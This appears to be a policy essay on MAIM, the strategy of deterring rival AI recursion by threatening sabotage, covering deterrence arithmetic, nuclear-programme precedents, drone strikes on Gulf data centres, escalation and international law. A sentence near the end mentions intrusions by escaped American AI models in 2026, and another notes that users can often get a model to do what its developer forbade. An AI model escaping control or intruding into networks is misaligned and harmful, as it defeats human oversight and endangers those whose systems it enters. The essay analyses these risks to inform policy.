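Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubt that even a believable threat would deter a rival state. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they write that halting AI development "would entail essentially the same costs" as suffering an attack, since the state loses its programme in both cases. In the formula, R then equals −C, so the required chance of sabotage is 100 percent, however large the loss without punishment.

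This is a serious objection to a ban on all advanced AI, but a weaker one to a ban on recursion. An American company that kept people in charge of its research would keep its chips, staff, customers and existing models, and could go on improving those models. An attack on its data centres could deprive it of most of these assets. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly propose tying the threat to especially risky methods, to give a rival a reason to choose safer ones.

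But the American government would still have to believe that China had stopped too. If it suspected a secret Chinese recursion, everything American companies had kept would seem less valuable every month, and R would fall back towards −C or below it. So the answer to the RAND objection depends on a narrow ban and on inspections that neither country has yet accepted.

### When sabotage only causes a delay

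Abecassis raises a different objection, that sabotage would slow a project without stopping it. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to an earlier copy. Attacks on hardware would have to reach many machines of different kinds, run by different organisations, before anyone disconnected them. Missiles and drones would also have difficulty reaching enough targets. He has yet to see a war game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, though he admits his sample is small.

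Mazarr goes further and argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think the targets are more vulnerable than that, partly because the supply chains for the best hardware are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years.

The formula can allow for delay. If a share f of the gain survives the sabotage, the required chance becomes

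(G − R) / ((1 − f)G + C).

A 55 percent chance of being stopped completely was enough to deter a state with C at 10 and R at 40. If the state keeps half the gain even when it is stopped, the required chance rises to 100 percent. With C at 100, it rises only from 30 to 40 percent. This supports Abecassis's warning that a state whose sabotage works poorly will be tempted to add punishment, which he considers far more dangerous.

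How much of its gain a sabotaged project keeps depends mostly on the size of its lead. If the project is three months ahead, a six-month stoppage would let the rival overtake it, so even a delay would defeat the project's purpose. A nine-month lead would shrink to three months. The stoppage would have even less effect on a recursion already under way. A project that ran at ten times normal speed for three months would gain 27 months on its rival, and a six-month stoppage would reduce that lead to 21 months. Sabotage is therefore most effective during the preparations for a recursion, when a government also has the weakest evidence that one is coming.

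A saboteur can try more than once. Three independent attempts, each with a 30 percent chance of success, would give a 66 percent chance that at least one worked. But the victim would learn from each failure and repair the weakness, so the real figure would probably be lower. Each attempt would also risk retaliation. If the two countries sabotaged each other, as they commonly did in Abecassis's war games, neither would gain much on the other, but progress would slow in both, which people who mainly fear losing control of AI might welcome.

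Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM would help even if a determined state raced in spite of every threat. The threats might steer the state away from recursion and towards less dangerous methods. Protecting the project against sabotage would take money and people away from research, even if no attack came. Mild sabotage would also show the state that its rival objected and was prepared to do more.

These benefits are real, but they come from slowing a race and should not count as evidence that MAIM would prevent one. Protecting a project delays it, but also makes later sabotage less likely to succeed, so s falls just when the danger is greatest. Hendrycks and Khoja don't expect a race to reach that point, because they doubt that any state would bid for dominance regardless of the consequences if it foresaw such a strong response.

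### Would the government really do it?

So far s has been a single number, but a rival has to judge whether the other government would notice the project, dare to act and succeed in sabotaging it. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney worry about the second question. They list features that made nuclear deterrence reliable, including clear knowledge of who had attacked, weapons that would survive a first strike, and near certainty that retaliation would get through. They think AI sabotage lacks the first and may lack the other two. An attacker could disguise its work as another country's, and a developer could rebuild a destroyed data centre or move its training elsewhere.

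Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor a named saboteur, which is correct for deterrence by denial. Secrecy might even make the threat more believable, because a government that expects to escape blame has less to fear from carrying it out.

But secrecy makes sabotage a poor warning. If engineers in California find a corrupted training run and don't know whether to blame China, a criminal group or their own software, they learn nothing about where Beijing's red line is. An open attack would make the message clear but would also invite retaliation. A state could get around this by warning its rival privately before acting, but this would give the rival time to prepare.

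Wildeford and Delaney's other objection, that the target can deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate, seems stronger. They cite the American nuclear posture review of 2018, under which the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American superintelligence to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American threat as evidence that vague red lines work. But if that threat restrains China from cyberattacks on important American infrastructure, it may also restrain China from sabotaging American AI. Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that damage to one company's training run is much less serious than a national blackout, which is true of the mildest sabotage but not of attacks large enough to stop a recursion.

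Sabotaging a rival's project is worthwhile for a state when pD is greater than qW, where D is the harm it expects from the project, p is the chance that sabotage would prevent that harm, W is the harm of a war, and q is the amount sabotage adds to the chance of war. If p is 70 percent and war would be ten times as bad as the rival's success, the state should act only if it thinks sabotage adds less than 7 percentage points to the chance of war. If it thinks the rival's success would be as bad as war, that limit rises to 70 points. A threat of sabotage is therefore most believable from a government that expects to lose its independence if a rival builds superintelligence.

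A larger threat can therefore deter less if the rival seems less willing to carry it out. Take a state that values holding back at 40. A narrow threat against its project, with C at 10, deters it if the state sees at least a 55 percent chance that the threat will be carried out successfully. Suppose the state thinks its rival is 80 percent likely to act and that the sabotage is 75 percent likely to work. The combined chance is 60 percent, so the state holds back. If the rival instead threatens a much wider attack, with C at 100, a 30 percent chance is enough. But if the state thinks its rival is only 30 percent likely to risk such an attack, and the attack is again 75 percent likely to work, the combined chance is about 23 percent and the state races.

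Delaney's estimates put the threat near the borderline. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, and a 60 percent chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months, which makes a 42 percent chance of both. If Washington believes roughly the same, the threat would be enough where the required chance is 30 percent but not where it is 55 percent. He then gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down, which brings the whole sequence to about 25 percent. These are one researcher's guesses, and he treats the three steps as largely independent, but they help to show that a rival can be unlikely to back down even when a government probably fears its project.

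Custom and reputation also affect whether a rival believes a threat. Delaney observes that governments already treat cyberattacks as a normal part of rivalry, while physical attacks on another power's civilian AI are far outside current norms. He also recalls that China has issued many "final warnings" that it did not act on. Rehman and his RAND colleagues call the sabotage threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and the threat is self-defence, and they expect opinion to shift as governments understand the danger. That may happen, but a government can't rely now on legitimacy that its threat may only gain later.

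Mazarr adds that a side reaching superintelligence before it was attacked could probably prevent the attack, so even a sincere threat to act at the last moment may fail. A state that knows this may want to act early, which leads to fears that MAIM would put states on a hair trigger.

Stealing a rival's model weights may be the most believable threat, because it destroys nothing and spies already do such things. A defender of MAIM, replying beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article, wrote that such theft is arguably a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries. It would reduce G, since the owner would have to share its advantage, but it would not stop the project. It would also spread a dangerous system to a second government, so it would do nothing about the fear that AI might escape control.

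### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

States have attacked one another's nuclear programmes several times, and these attacks are the closest thing to a test of preventive sabotage. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nearly finished reactor outside Baghdad, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. The United Nations Security Council condemned the raid, with American support, but Iraq was busy fighting Iran and did not retaliate at once. The reactor never operated. Saddam Hussein's government then put far more effort into a secret uranium enrichment programme, whose size outsiders understood only after the Gulf War of 1991. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the raid turned a hesitant effort into a determined one. In the formula, the attack lowered R, because it gave Iraq's leaders a stronger reason to think they were unsafe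 without a bomb.

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, destroyed roughly 1,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. Abecassis estimates that this was about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have affected. Most experts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel. Iran replaced the machines, and estimates of the delay range from a few months to about two years. Because the attack did not lead to a war, it is the best precedent for covert sabotage as a low-risk response, but it is weak evidence that sabotage can end a programme.

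In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites during a twelve-day war. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at months, while the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, then suspended cooperation with international inspectors. The inspectors could no longer account for its stock of highly enriched uranium, which left the attackers knowing much less about the programme they had tried to stop.

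The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, eight months after the first war. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, judges that efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities, and to force it to give up the programme in negotiations, have not so far succeeded. In September 2025, between the two wars, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American action against Iran. Events since then make the comparison less favourable to MAIM, because even an overwhelmingly stronger attacker has had to attack again.

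| Attack | Effect on the programme | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | Ended one route to a bomb | International condemnation and a larger secret programme |
| Stuxnet, found in 2010 | A few months to about two years of delay | Iran replaced the machines; no war |
| Strikes on Iran, June 2025 | Months to two years of delay, by American estimates | Missile attacks and the loss of inspections |
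| War with Iran, from February 2026 | The programme had not ended by late 2026 | A regional war |

AI projects differ from these programmes in two ways that help a saboteur. A delay of one or two years did not prevent Iran from rebuilding, but it could easily decide an AI race, because it would be longer than any current estimate of the American lead over China. An AI developer would also find it harder to continue in secret as Iraq did, at least while a recursion needs a great many chips. On the other hand, developers can copy a model to another building, which is impossible with a reactor, and they can buy chips that have many ordinary uses. In both fields, the scientists keep their knowledge after the equipment is gone.

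The largest difference is the danger to the attacker. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, but China, Russia and the United States do. The United States left China's nuclear programme alone in the 1960s even before China had a bomb. The record therefore gives some support to the claim that sabotage can delay a rival's programme, but very little to the claim that one nuclear power would openly attack another to cause such a delay.

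### Data centres in the Iran war

The 2026 war also brought the first deliberate wartime attacks on commercial data centres, according to an analysis from Georgia Tech. On 1 March, the day after the war began, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the United Arab Emirates. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* reports that debris from a nearby strike damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain. It is less clear whether Iran meant to hit that one.

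The drones caused structural damage and cut power. They knocked out two of the three zones in AWS's Emirati region, which was designed to keep services running if one zone failed (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*). *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) describes outages in banking and payments.

More than six months later, AWS announced that it could not restore data that customers had stored only in one of the Emirati zones. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, adds that the Bahrain region was effectively offline. Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) reports the same lasting damage. By then the attacks were also testing the Gulf states' multibillion-dollar plans to become a centre for AI, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare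 Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026).

These strikes are good evidence for one part of MAIM. A middling military power, using drones that cost a tiny fraction of what a data centre does, put large sites out of action for half a year, which is longer than some estimates of America's lead over China in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja were right that such buildings are hard to protect from physical attack.

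The strikes are much weaker evidence that sabotage would stop an AI company. The sites were part of a general cloud service, and nobody has reported that a frontier model was being trained there. Amazon could direct customers to its other regions, and it plans to spend $220 billion on infrastructure in 2026. A developer with several large sites might recover in the same way, though it would lose more if one site held most of the chips its research needed.

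Iran also acted under unusual conditions. The war had begun the day before, so Iran did not risk starting one, and it struck American property in smaller neighbouring countries. A Chinese attack on a data centre in Texas during peacetime would be a very different decision. Delaney similarly argues that attacks on American AI would seem less outlandish if hostilities over Taiwan were already under way. Governments should probably expect data centres to be targets in future wars, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM.

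The outages in banking and payments also make denial harder to distinguish from punishment. A saboteur might intend only to stop an AI project, but if the same building serves banks and hospitals, the victim will experience a wider attack and may respond accordingly. A state can therefore make the narrow threat that works best in the calculation only against sites that do little besides AI work, or with sabotage precise enough to spare the other customers.

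### Who would make the threat

A threat also needs someone with the authority to make it. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that military and intelligence agencies routinely prepare attacks. But someone still has to decide which Chinese project would justify an attack, tell Beijing, and persuade the rest of the government to stand by the decision.

The United States does not seem to have given that job to anyone. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., July 2026) examined the closely related question of how the United States should deter attacks on its own AI. Specialists from industry, government and civil society, consulted through interviews and a workshop, placed a national AI deterrence strategy among the most important priorities. The country has long experience of deterrence in other fields, but "no office currently owns the process" of extending it to threats against AI.

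Gekker and colleagues want a detailed, mostly secret policy to guide the agencies, along with a short, somewhat ambiguous public statement. Writing the policy would involve the National Security Council, the intelligence agencies and the departments responsible for defence, diplomacy, finance and trade. It would also involve the companies that own the models, because the government has made no clear commitment to protect them. Gekker and colleagues note that American officials can usually identify the source of a major cyberattack, but have more trouble proving it in public. A declared policy could also help an enemy, since naming certain AI systems as vital would reveal what to attack.

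Their proposal covers only half of what MAIM requires and conflicts with the other half. It would promise sanctions or other penalties for anyone who sabotaged American AI, but MAIM needs China to be able to threaten such sabotage if an American company begins a recursion. Wildeford and Delaney describe a full alternative to MAIM, in which the United States would protect its projects, hide their progress and commit to massive retaliation for any sabotage. They call it risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed limits. If it worked, Chinese threats would lose most of their force, and the United States could still choose to race.

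An American government could try to combine the two policies by punishing theft and sabotage of permitted projects while accepting that any project attempting a forbidden recursion would lose this protection. That would assure Beijing that Washington accepted its threat against forbidden projects, and would give American companies a strong reason to stay within the limit. But a president would have to tell voters that the government would not respond to some foreign attacks on American companies, and no office is responsible for deciding which ones.

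## Keeping a response from growing into a war

A government that sabotages a rival's AI project knows how much damage it intends and when it plans to stop, but the rival sees only a failed training run or a burning building. The rival has to guess whether the attack is over, and a wrong guess could turn a limited response into a war.

### How a limited attack spreads

Governments are especially likely to misread each other in cyberspace, because spying and sabotage both begin with breaking into a network. In February 2024 American agencies warned that a Chinese hacking group, Volt Typhoon, had entered the networks of power, water and transport companies, apparently so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. China denied it. If the agencies found similar intruders in an AI company's network during a dispute over recursion, they might conclude that an attack was about to begin, even if the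 intruders had orders only to spy.

An attack can also hurt people unconnected to the project. The strikes on Amazon's data centres, for example, interrupted banking and payments. The harm can spread through the power grid as well. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in northern Virginia made about 60 data centres switch to backup power at once, which left the grid with roughly 1,500 megawatts more than it needed. Operators coped, but a saboteur who disconnected several large sites could not be sure that they would cope again. A president might overlook a ruined training run, but would find it harder to overlook a blackout because voters would notice it.

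The victim may also retaliate outside AI, wherever it is strongest. China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many advanced products need, in response to American tariffs in 2025, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Beijing could do the same after an attack on a Chinese laboratory, and Washington might answer with financial sanctions. Neither side could easily tell whether the other's response was proportionate, because there is no common measure for comparing a loss of rare earth supplies with the loss of a training run.

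Time pressure makes these problems worse. A government that suspects a forbidden project can attack now or spend a month checking. Checking may save it from attacking a harmless project, but the attack may work less well a month later, after the rival has copied its models to other sites. Let t be the chance that the suspicion is right, D the harm the project would do, and K the cost of attacking, including the risk of war. Let a and b be the chances that an attack would succeed now and in a month. Attacking now costs K + t(1 − a)D on average. Waiting, and then attacking only if the suspicion proves right, costs t[K + (1 − b)D]. Waiting is therefore better when

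K/D > (a − b) × t/(1 − t).

The table gives the value of K/D above which a government should wait. The first row uses the reliability of one alarm from the earlier example, and the last row uses the reliability of two independent alarms.

| Chance that the suspicion is right | Delay lowers the chance of success by 20 points | Delay lowers it by 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 9% | 2% |
| 50% | 20% | 5% |
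| 81% | 85% | 21% |

With an 81 percent chance of being right and a 20-point loss from delay, the government should wait only if attacking would do at least 85 percent as much harm as the project's success. If the loss from delay is only 5 points, it should wait in many more cases. If the rival pauses the project during inspections, a and b are equal, so the government loses nothing by waiting, however strong its suspicion.

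A pause is thus probably the best thing an accused government can offer. But it would delay a harmless project by a month, and a rival could make false accusations just to slow a competitor down. The two governments could limit both problems by allowing each side only one or two requests for a pause a year.

### The rungs of the ladder

The strategist Herman Kahn popularised the idea of an escalation ladder in 1965 with a 44-rung version. The ladder that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose for MAIM has five rungs: espionage, covert sabotage, overt cyberattack, physical attack and wider hostilities. They are ordered roughly from least to most violent, but a designer should also ask what the target would know at each rung and how it could back down.

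Espionage often goes unnoticed. A target that discovers it learns little about its rival's red line, since governments also spy on harmless projects. The usual responses, such as expelling diplomats or charging hackers, are familiar and rarely lead to escalation. The rival has not demanded anything yet, but a target that wants to reassure it can explain the project or allow an inspection.

After covert sabotage, the target may notice only that its model is worse than expected. If it suspects an attack, it can repair the damage without telling the public, which leaves its leaders under less pressure to hit back. Governments have used secrecy this way before. Soviet pilots fought American ones in the Korean War, and officials in Washington who knew kept quiet, partly because they feared the public would demand a wider war.

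The same secrecy weakens the signal, so the attacker may have to explain privately what it did and why, which makes the attack harder to deny. If the message works, this is the easiest rung for the target to back down from, because it can cancel the project and blame technical problems or cost.

An overt cyberattack leaves no doubt that someone has attacked, and the attacker can say openly what would end the attack. But giving in to a public demand is humiliating, so the target would need an excuse, such as a safety review it could claim to have planned anyway. A cyberattack can also spread beyond its target. In 2017 the Russian malware NotPetya, aimed at Ukraine, crippled companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk, and caused about $10 billion in damage. Officials in a third country hit by such an attack might not know at first that their country was not the target.

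Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that physical attacks will probably be unnecessary. Such attacks can kill people and can't be undone. Between nuclear powers, a missile aimed at one data centre could also look for several minutes like the start of a nuclear war, because radar can detect an incoming missile but can't show whether it carries a nuclear warhead.

Even a physical attack need not lead to retaliation if both governments keep quiet. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building in its eastern desert. Israel did not admit the attack until 2018, and Syria cleared the site and denied that it had been a reactor. Israeli officials had hoped their silence would let Syria's president avoid a war, and he did not retaliate. But Syria had no nuclear weapons, and few people knew the building existed, whereas nobody could keep an attack on a large data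 centre in Texas secret.

Wider hostilities differ in kind from action against an AI project because they hit targets unrelated to AI. A country whose ports are under attack can't easily tell whether stopping its AI project would end the fighting or whether its enemy now wants more. The original threat depended on assuring the country that stopping would be enough, and wider attacks destroy that assurance.

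The escalation ladder lacks the steps a government would want to try before sabotage: a formal question, a private warning, a request for a pause, or limits on trade. It also needs a way to de-escalate. For each step, planners could decide beforehand what would make them stop, and tell the target those conditions when they act. Otherwise the target may think that concessions will only bring further demands.

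### Would the safeguards work?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want both sides to understand the escalation ladder in advance, so that neither mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. This would help with overt attacks but could make sabotage more common. Glenn Snyder, who introduced the distinction between denial and punishment, argued in 1965 that two nuclear powers may feel freer to fight smaller wars when they feel sure that neither will start a nuclear one. If Beijing and Washington agreed that covert sabotage was a minor matter, both would probably do more of it. Someone who mainly fears a nuclear exchange or an uncontrolled AI may accept that, but it is a poor result for someone who wants fewer attacks.

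They also want data centres far from cities. Distance would reduce deaths from a physical attack, but it wouldn't protect people elsewhere who rely on the computers. It could perhaps make an attack more likely, because a rival may be more willing to bomb a building in a desert than one beside a hospital. Some data centres are also already in cities, such as Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has roughly 600,000 people.

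A related safeguard would spare data centres that run consumer AI services. This would give companies a reason to keep risky research separate from ordinary business, and the public less reason to demand retaliation. But a company could put its highly automated AI research in the same building as a popular chatbot and use the customers as a shield. The promise to spare consumer services would therefore have to apply only if companies kept such research out of those buildings, and inspectors would have to check that they did.

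The last safeguard is an agreement not to harden AI facilities against attack. It is modelled on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which allowed each superpower only two defended sites, and from 1974 only one. Each side could check the other's compliance by satellite, because missile defences need large radars and launchers. A similar agreement between two governments might work for visible protections, such as putting their largest data centres deep underground or surrounding them with air defences, because satellites would probably detect most violations.

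They could not check cyber defences that way, and they would not want to ban most of them, since these also keep out criminals and terrorists. Physical defences raise a similar problem because, after the attacks in the Gulf, an owner would have good reason to protect a data centre against cheap drones, including ones a small armed group might launch. An agreement could permit defences against a few drones while banning those that could stop a major power's missiles. The United States left the 1972 treaty in 2002 after giving the required six months' notice. At ten times normal speed, an AI project would make five years of progress in six months, so an AI agreement would need a longer notice period or a pause on recursion until the notice period ended.

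### A hair trigger, with or without MAIM

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues fear that MAIM would make both sides quick to attack, because a government that waited for better evidence might lose its chance. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the same pressures exist in any race to superintelligence, and that rational states cannot avoid escalation unless they cooperate.

Their reply assumes that governments already fear a rival's superintelligence enough to attack, or soon will. Mazarr doubts this. He reports that American officials think they are ahead and can stay there, and that most accounts of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. If he is right, a public American doctrine of sabotage could persuade Beijing to fear an American superintelligence, which does not yet worry it much.

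That argument was stronger when Mazarr made it in early 2026. The share of Anthropic's research that AI leads has risen sharply since then, and if the trend continues, Chinese officials may become alarmed whatever Washington announces. Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that the danger would remain if MAIM were rejected, but this doesn't justify every part of the proposal. Pauses, warnings and an agreed way to back down would make a crisis safer whether or not anyone adopted MAIM, so they deserve support even from people who reject preparing attacks on a rival's data centres. Those preparations could give officials less time to decide.

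Governments can avoid acting faster than they have to. They could require a named leader to approve each act of sabotage, forbid automatic responses, and demand a fresh review of the evidence before each escalation.

### When states start preventive wars

Preventive wars can happen even when both sides see the situation clearly. Suppose a government expects that a war now would leave it with 40 percent of what it values, after losses. If it waits, its rival will become so strong that the government can count on keeping only 10 percent. The rival would promise it 45 percent to avoid a war. Both would be better off under that deal, but the rival could break its promise once it had grown stronger, so the government may attack anyway. The political scientist Robert Powell showed in 2006 that a large, fast shift in power can cause wars in this way.

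Political scientists studying such wars usually ask how large the coming shift is, how soon it will come and how certain it seems. They also ask whether an attack would prevent it, what the attacker would lose, and whether the weaker side has other ways to protect itself, such as allies or a nuclear deterrent. The shift from AI would be large if a recursion works, but it seems uncertain, and nuclear weapons make attacking another great power extremely dangerous.

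*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) builds a framework of variables that affect the risk of preventive war and applies it to three scenarios involving artificial general intelligence (AGI). It concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

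This second finding is a problem for MAIM, which is mostly about attacks on the leader by states that are behind. A plausible explanation is that a state that is behind has to attack a strong opponent before anyone knows what the project will achieve, while a state that already has AGI knows what it stands to lose and may expect its new capabilities to make an attack easier. The aim of keeping a strategic advantage could therefore lead to war if Washington came to believe that only an attack would keep China from catching up.

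The United States was in a comparable position from 1945 to 1949, when no other country had nuclear weapons. Some Americans argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it built a bomb, and their government refused. This is consistent with a low probability of war, but one case can't show how a government would act if it thought it could win with few losses.

### Protection, punishment and reassurance

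MAIM is a strategy for the state that might attack. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describes three ways a state can avoid an attack on its own AI projects. It can harden, hide or duplicate its facilities so that an attack seems likely to fail. It can threaten to punish the attacker. Or it can reassure and reward the rival, for example with transparency or an agreement to share technology, so that peace looks better than attacking.

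Protection, as already described, can also let a project complete a recursion undisturbed. Punishment works best against an obvious missile strike and less well against a hidden cyberattack or the murder of a scientist, because the victim may never be sure whom to punish, and a threat of massive retaliation for a small attack is hard to believe. Reassurance avoids both difficulties and is the only one of the three that does not weaken MAIM, but it requires the rival to believe a promise about power that nobody has yet had.

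*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could make that promise believable. It defines "trampling" as using an AI advantage to threaten another country's survival, and looks for ways the United States could show that it would not do this. The paper does not insist that such an advantage is possible, since the fear of it could be enough to start a war.

They find two main obstacles. First, a penalty large enough to restrain the United States today may be trivial to a country with overwhelming power. Second, leaders and their aims change, so a rival that trusts the current president may not trust the next one. Making sacrifices in advance to show good intentions does not solve this. An aggressive government would make them too, since it would gain even more than a peaceful one from being left alone until it was ready.

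A better signal would harm the United States only if it broke its promise. Public promises work this way because breaking one damages a government's reputation, but American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries may have no way to punish a superpower that no longer needs them. Patell and Guest therefore consider escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival. Money would work less well, because an amount that seems enormous today might mean little to an economy transformed by powerful AI.

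The more ambitious measures would try to calm fears of domination by making trampling physically difficult. Developers could build AI systems that refuse to help with it, or weapons that fire only in response to an attack. But users can often get a model to do what its developer forbade. Locking the refusal into every successor, as Delaney suggests, would also make it harder to correct a system whose goals turned out to be wrong, which could increase the danger of losing control.

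More modest steps are available now. American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could demand more say over a first strike and secret operations. Officials could repeat the same assurances in regular talks, so that a rival could notice if American aims were changing. Patell and Guest think that no single step would be enough but that several together might be.

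Their most persuasive point is that reassurance doesn't have to be complete. Suppose, for illustration, that Beijing sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States will get it, and a 40 percent chance that Washington would then use it for trampling. The overall risk is 10 percent, and measures that halve the last figure reduce it to 5 percent. If Beijing were certain of the first two, the risk would be 40 percent, and the same measures would still leave 20 percent. If Beijing would start a preventive war only when it put the risk above 8 percent, those measures would be enough in the first case but not in the second. A rival that still has doubts therefore needs less reassurance than one that is sure of the danger.

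Mazarr also proposes that the United States and China each formally promise not to attack the other's AI progress. He admits that such promises would hardly remove distrust. They would also conflict with MAIM unless they covered only permitted projects, and that limit would give both sides a reason to define "permitted" clearly.

### What international law allows

The United Nations Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another. The main exceptions are self-defence and action authorised by the Security Council. The Council could not authorise an attack on an American or Chinese project over that country's objection, because both countries have a veto. Any lawful physical attack on such a project would therefore have to count as self-defence.

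Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about whether a state may act before it is attacked. Many who accept anticipatory self-defence rely on a standard that US secretary of state Daniel Webster set out after British forces destroyed the steamer Caroline in 1837. The need to act had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A government that spends weeks discussing whether a rival's research has become a recursion can hardly meet that test.

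Hendrycks and Khoja call the threat of sabotage self-defence and say it can be proportionate when a rival seeks complete power. The moral argument may persuade someone who shares their view of superintelligence, but the legal argument is weak because building a dangerous capability is not an armed attack, and most states reject a right to attack merely because a rival may become too strong. The Security Council took that view of Israel's raid on Osirak. The United States has sometimes argued for a looser idea of imminence, and it partly justified the 2025 strikes on Iran as defence of another country. Patell and Guest warn that a government could use similar reasoning to excuse an attack with AI-derived weapons. If a strike would be unlawful, so would a clear public threat to carry it out, which is a problem for a strategy that depends on public threats.

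The law on the lower rungs is less clear. International law has no general ban on espionage, though nearly every country punishes foreign spies. Many governments and lawyers judge a cyberattack by its effects, so one that destroys equipment or kills people may count as a use of force. Quietly spoiling a training run probably would not, but it could still violate the target's sovereignty or the rule against coercive interference. States also disagree about when force justifies self-defence. The United States holds that any unlawful use of force can, while the International Court of Justice distinguishes the gravest uses, which can, from lesser ones. Washington might therefore see grounds for a military response to an attack that Beijing considered too small to justify one.

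A state can also respond to another's wrongful act with countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts meant to make the wrongdoer comply. They must not involve force, must be proportionate, and should be reversible where possible. The state should normally demand compliance first and offer to negotiate. The law on countermeasures currently gives a state little justification for sabotaging an AI project, because no treaty forbids recursive self-improvement. A lawyer might argue that a reckless project violates the duty to prevent serious harm across borders, but no court has applied that duty to AI research.

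If the United States and China agreed by treaty to ban recursion without human approval, a violation would then be a wrongful act, and the other side could lawfully respond with some measures short of force. These would clearly include suspending trade obligations and might include a temporary cyber disruption. In the treaty, each side could even consent to a specific interruption, such as the shutdown of a declared site until inspectors had visited, but the treaty would still not make bombing lawful.

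A state could also plead necessity if it had no other way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. This defence seems best suited to an AI that is about to escape control. But courts apply it strictly, and it can't excuse aggression. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's claim that environmental danger allowed it to abandon a dam project, partly because the danger was too uncertain. A government relying on forecasts of superintelligence would probably face the same objection.

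American law also places a check on covert sabotage. As Patell and Guest explain, the president must normally notify the congressional intelligence committees within 48 hours of approving a covert action and before it begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can notify only eight members of Congress, or sometimes delay notice. Those exceptions protect secrecy, but they also let a very small group start escalating.

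### Lines between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, after a three-day summit in Washington, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to create a channel for incidents involving AI and to hold a regular AI dialogue, with the next exchange due in November. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), use nearly the same words, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". According to ABC News, the two countries would separately sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

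Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told an audience in New York that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. After the meeting, he announced that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This could reduce the danger of an automatic military response, but it does not limit AI research, so a company could run a full recursion without breaking it.

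The channel was still mostly an outline shortly before the Shenzhen meeting. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public account of who would staff it, which incidents the governments would report, or what either side should do after an alert. It also cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared answers to these questions, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. After an intrusion like those by escaped American AI models in 2026, a prompt message to the victims' government could explain what had happened before anyone blamed a hostile state.

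A crisis line between the United States and China helps only if both sides answer it. The two countries have had a secure link between their leaders since 1998 and agreed on a military one in 2008, according to War on the Rocks. Yet in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China did not take a call from the American defence secretary. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK China* (2024), an expert named Zhao says Beijing usually prefers private, direct messages when it truly wants to defuse a crisis. China might therefore answer in a severe emergency even though it did not in a lesser one, but it would be risky to test this for the first time during an attack on a data centre.

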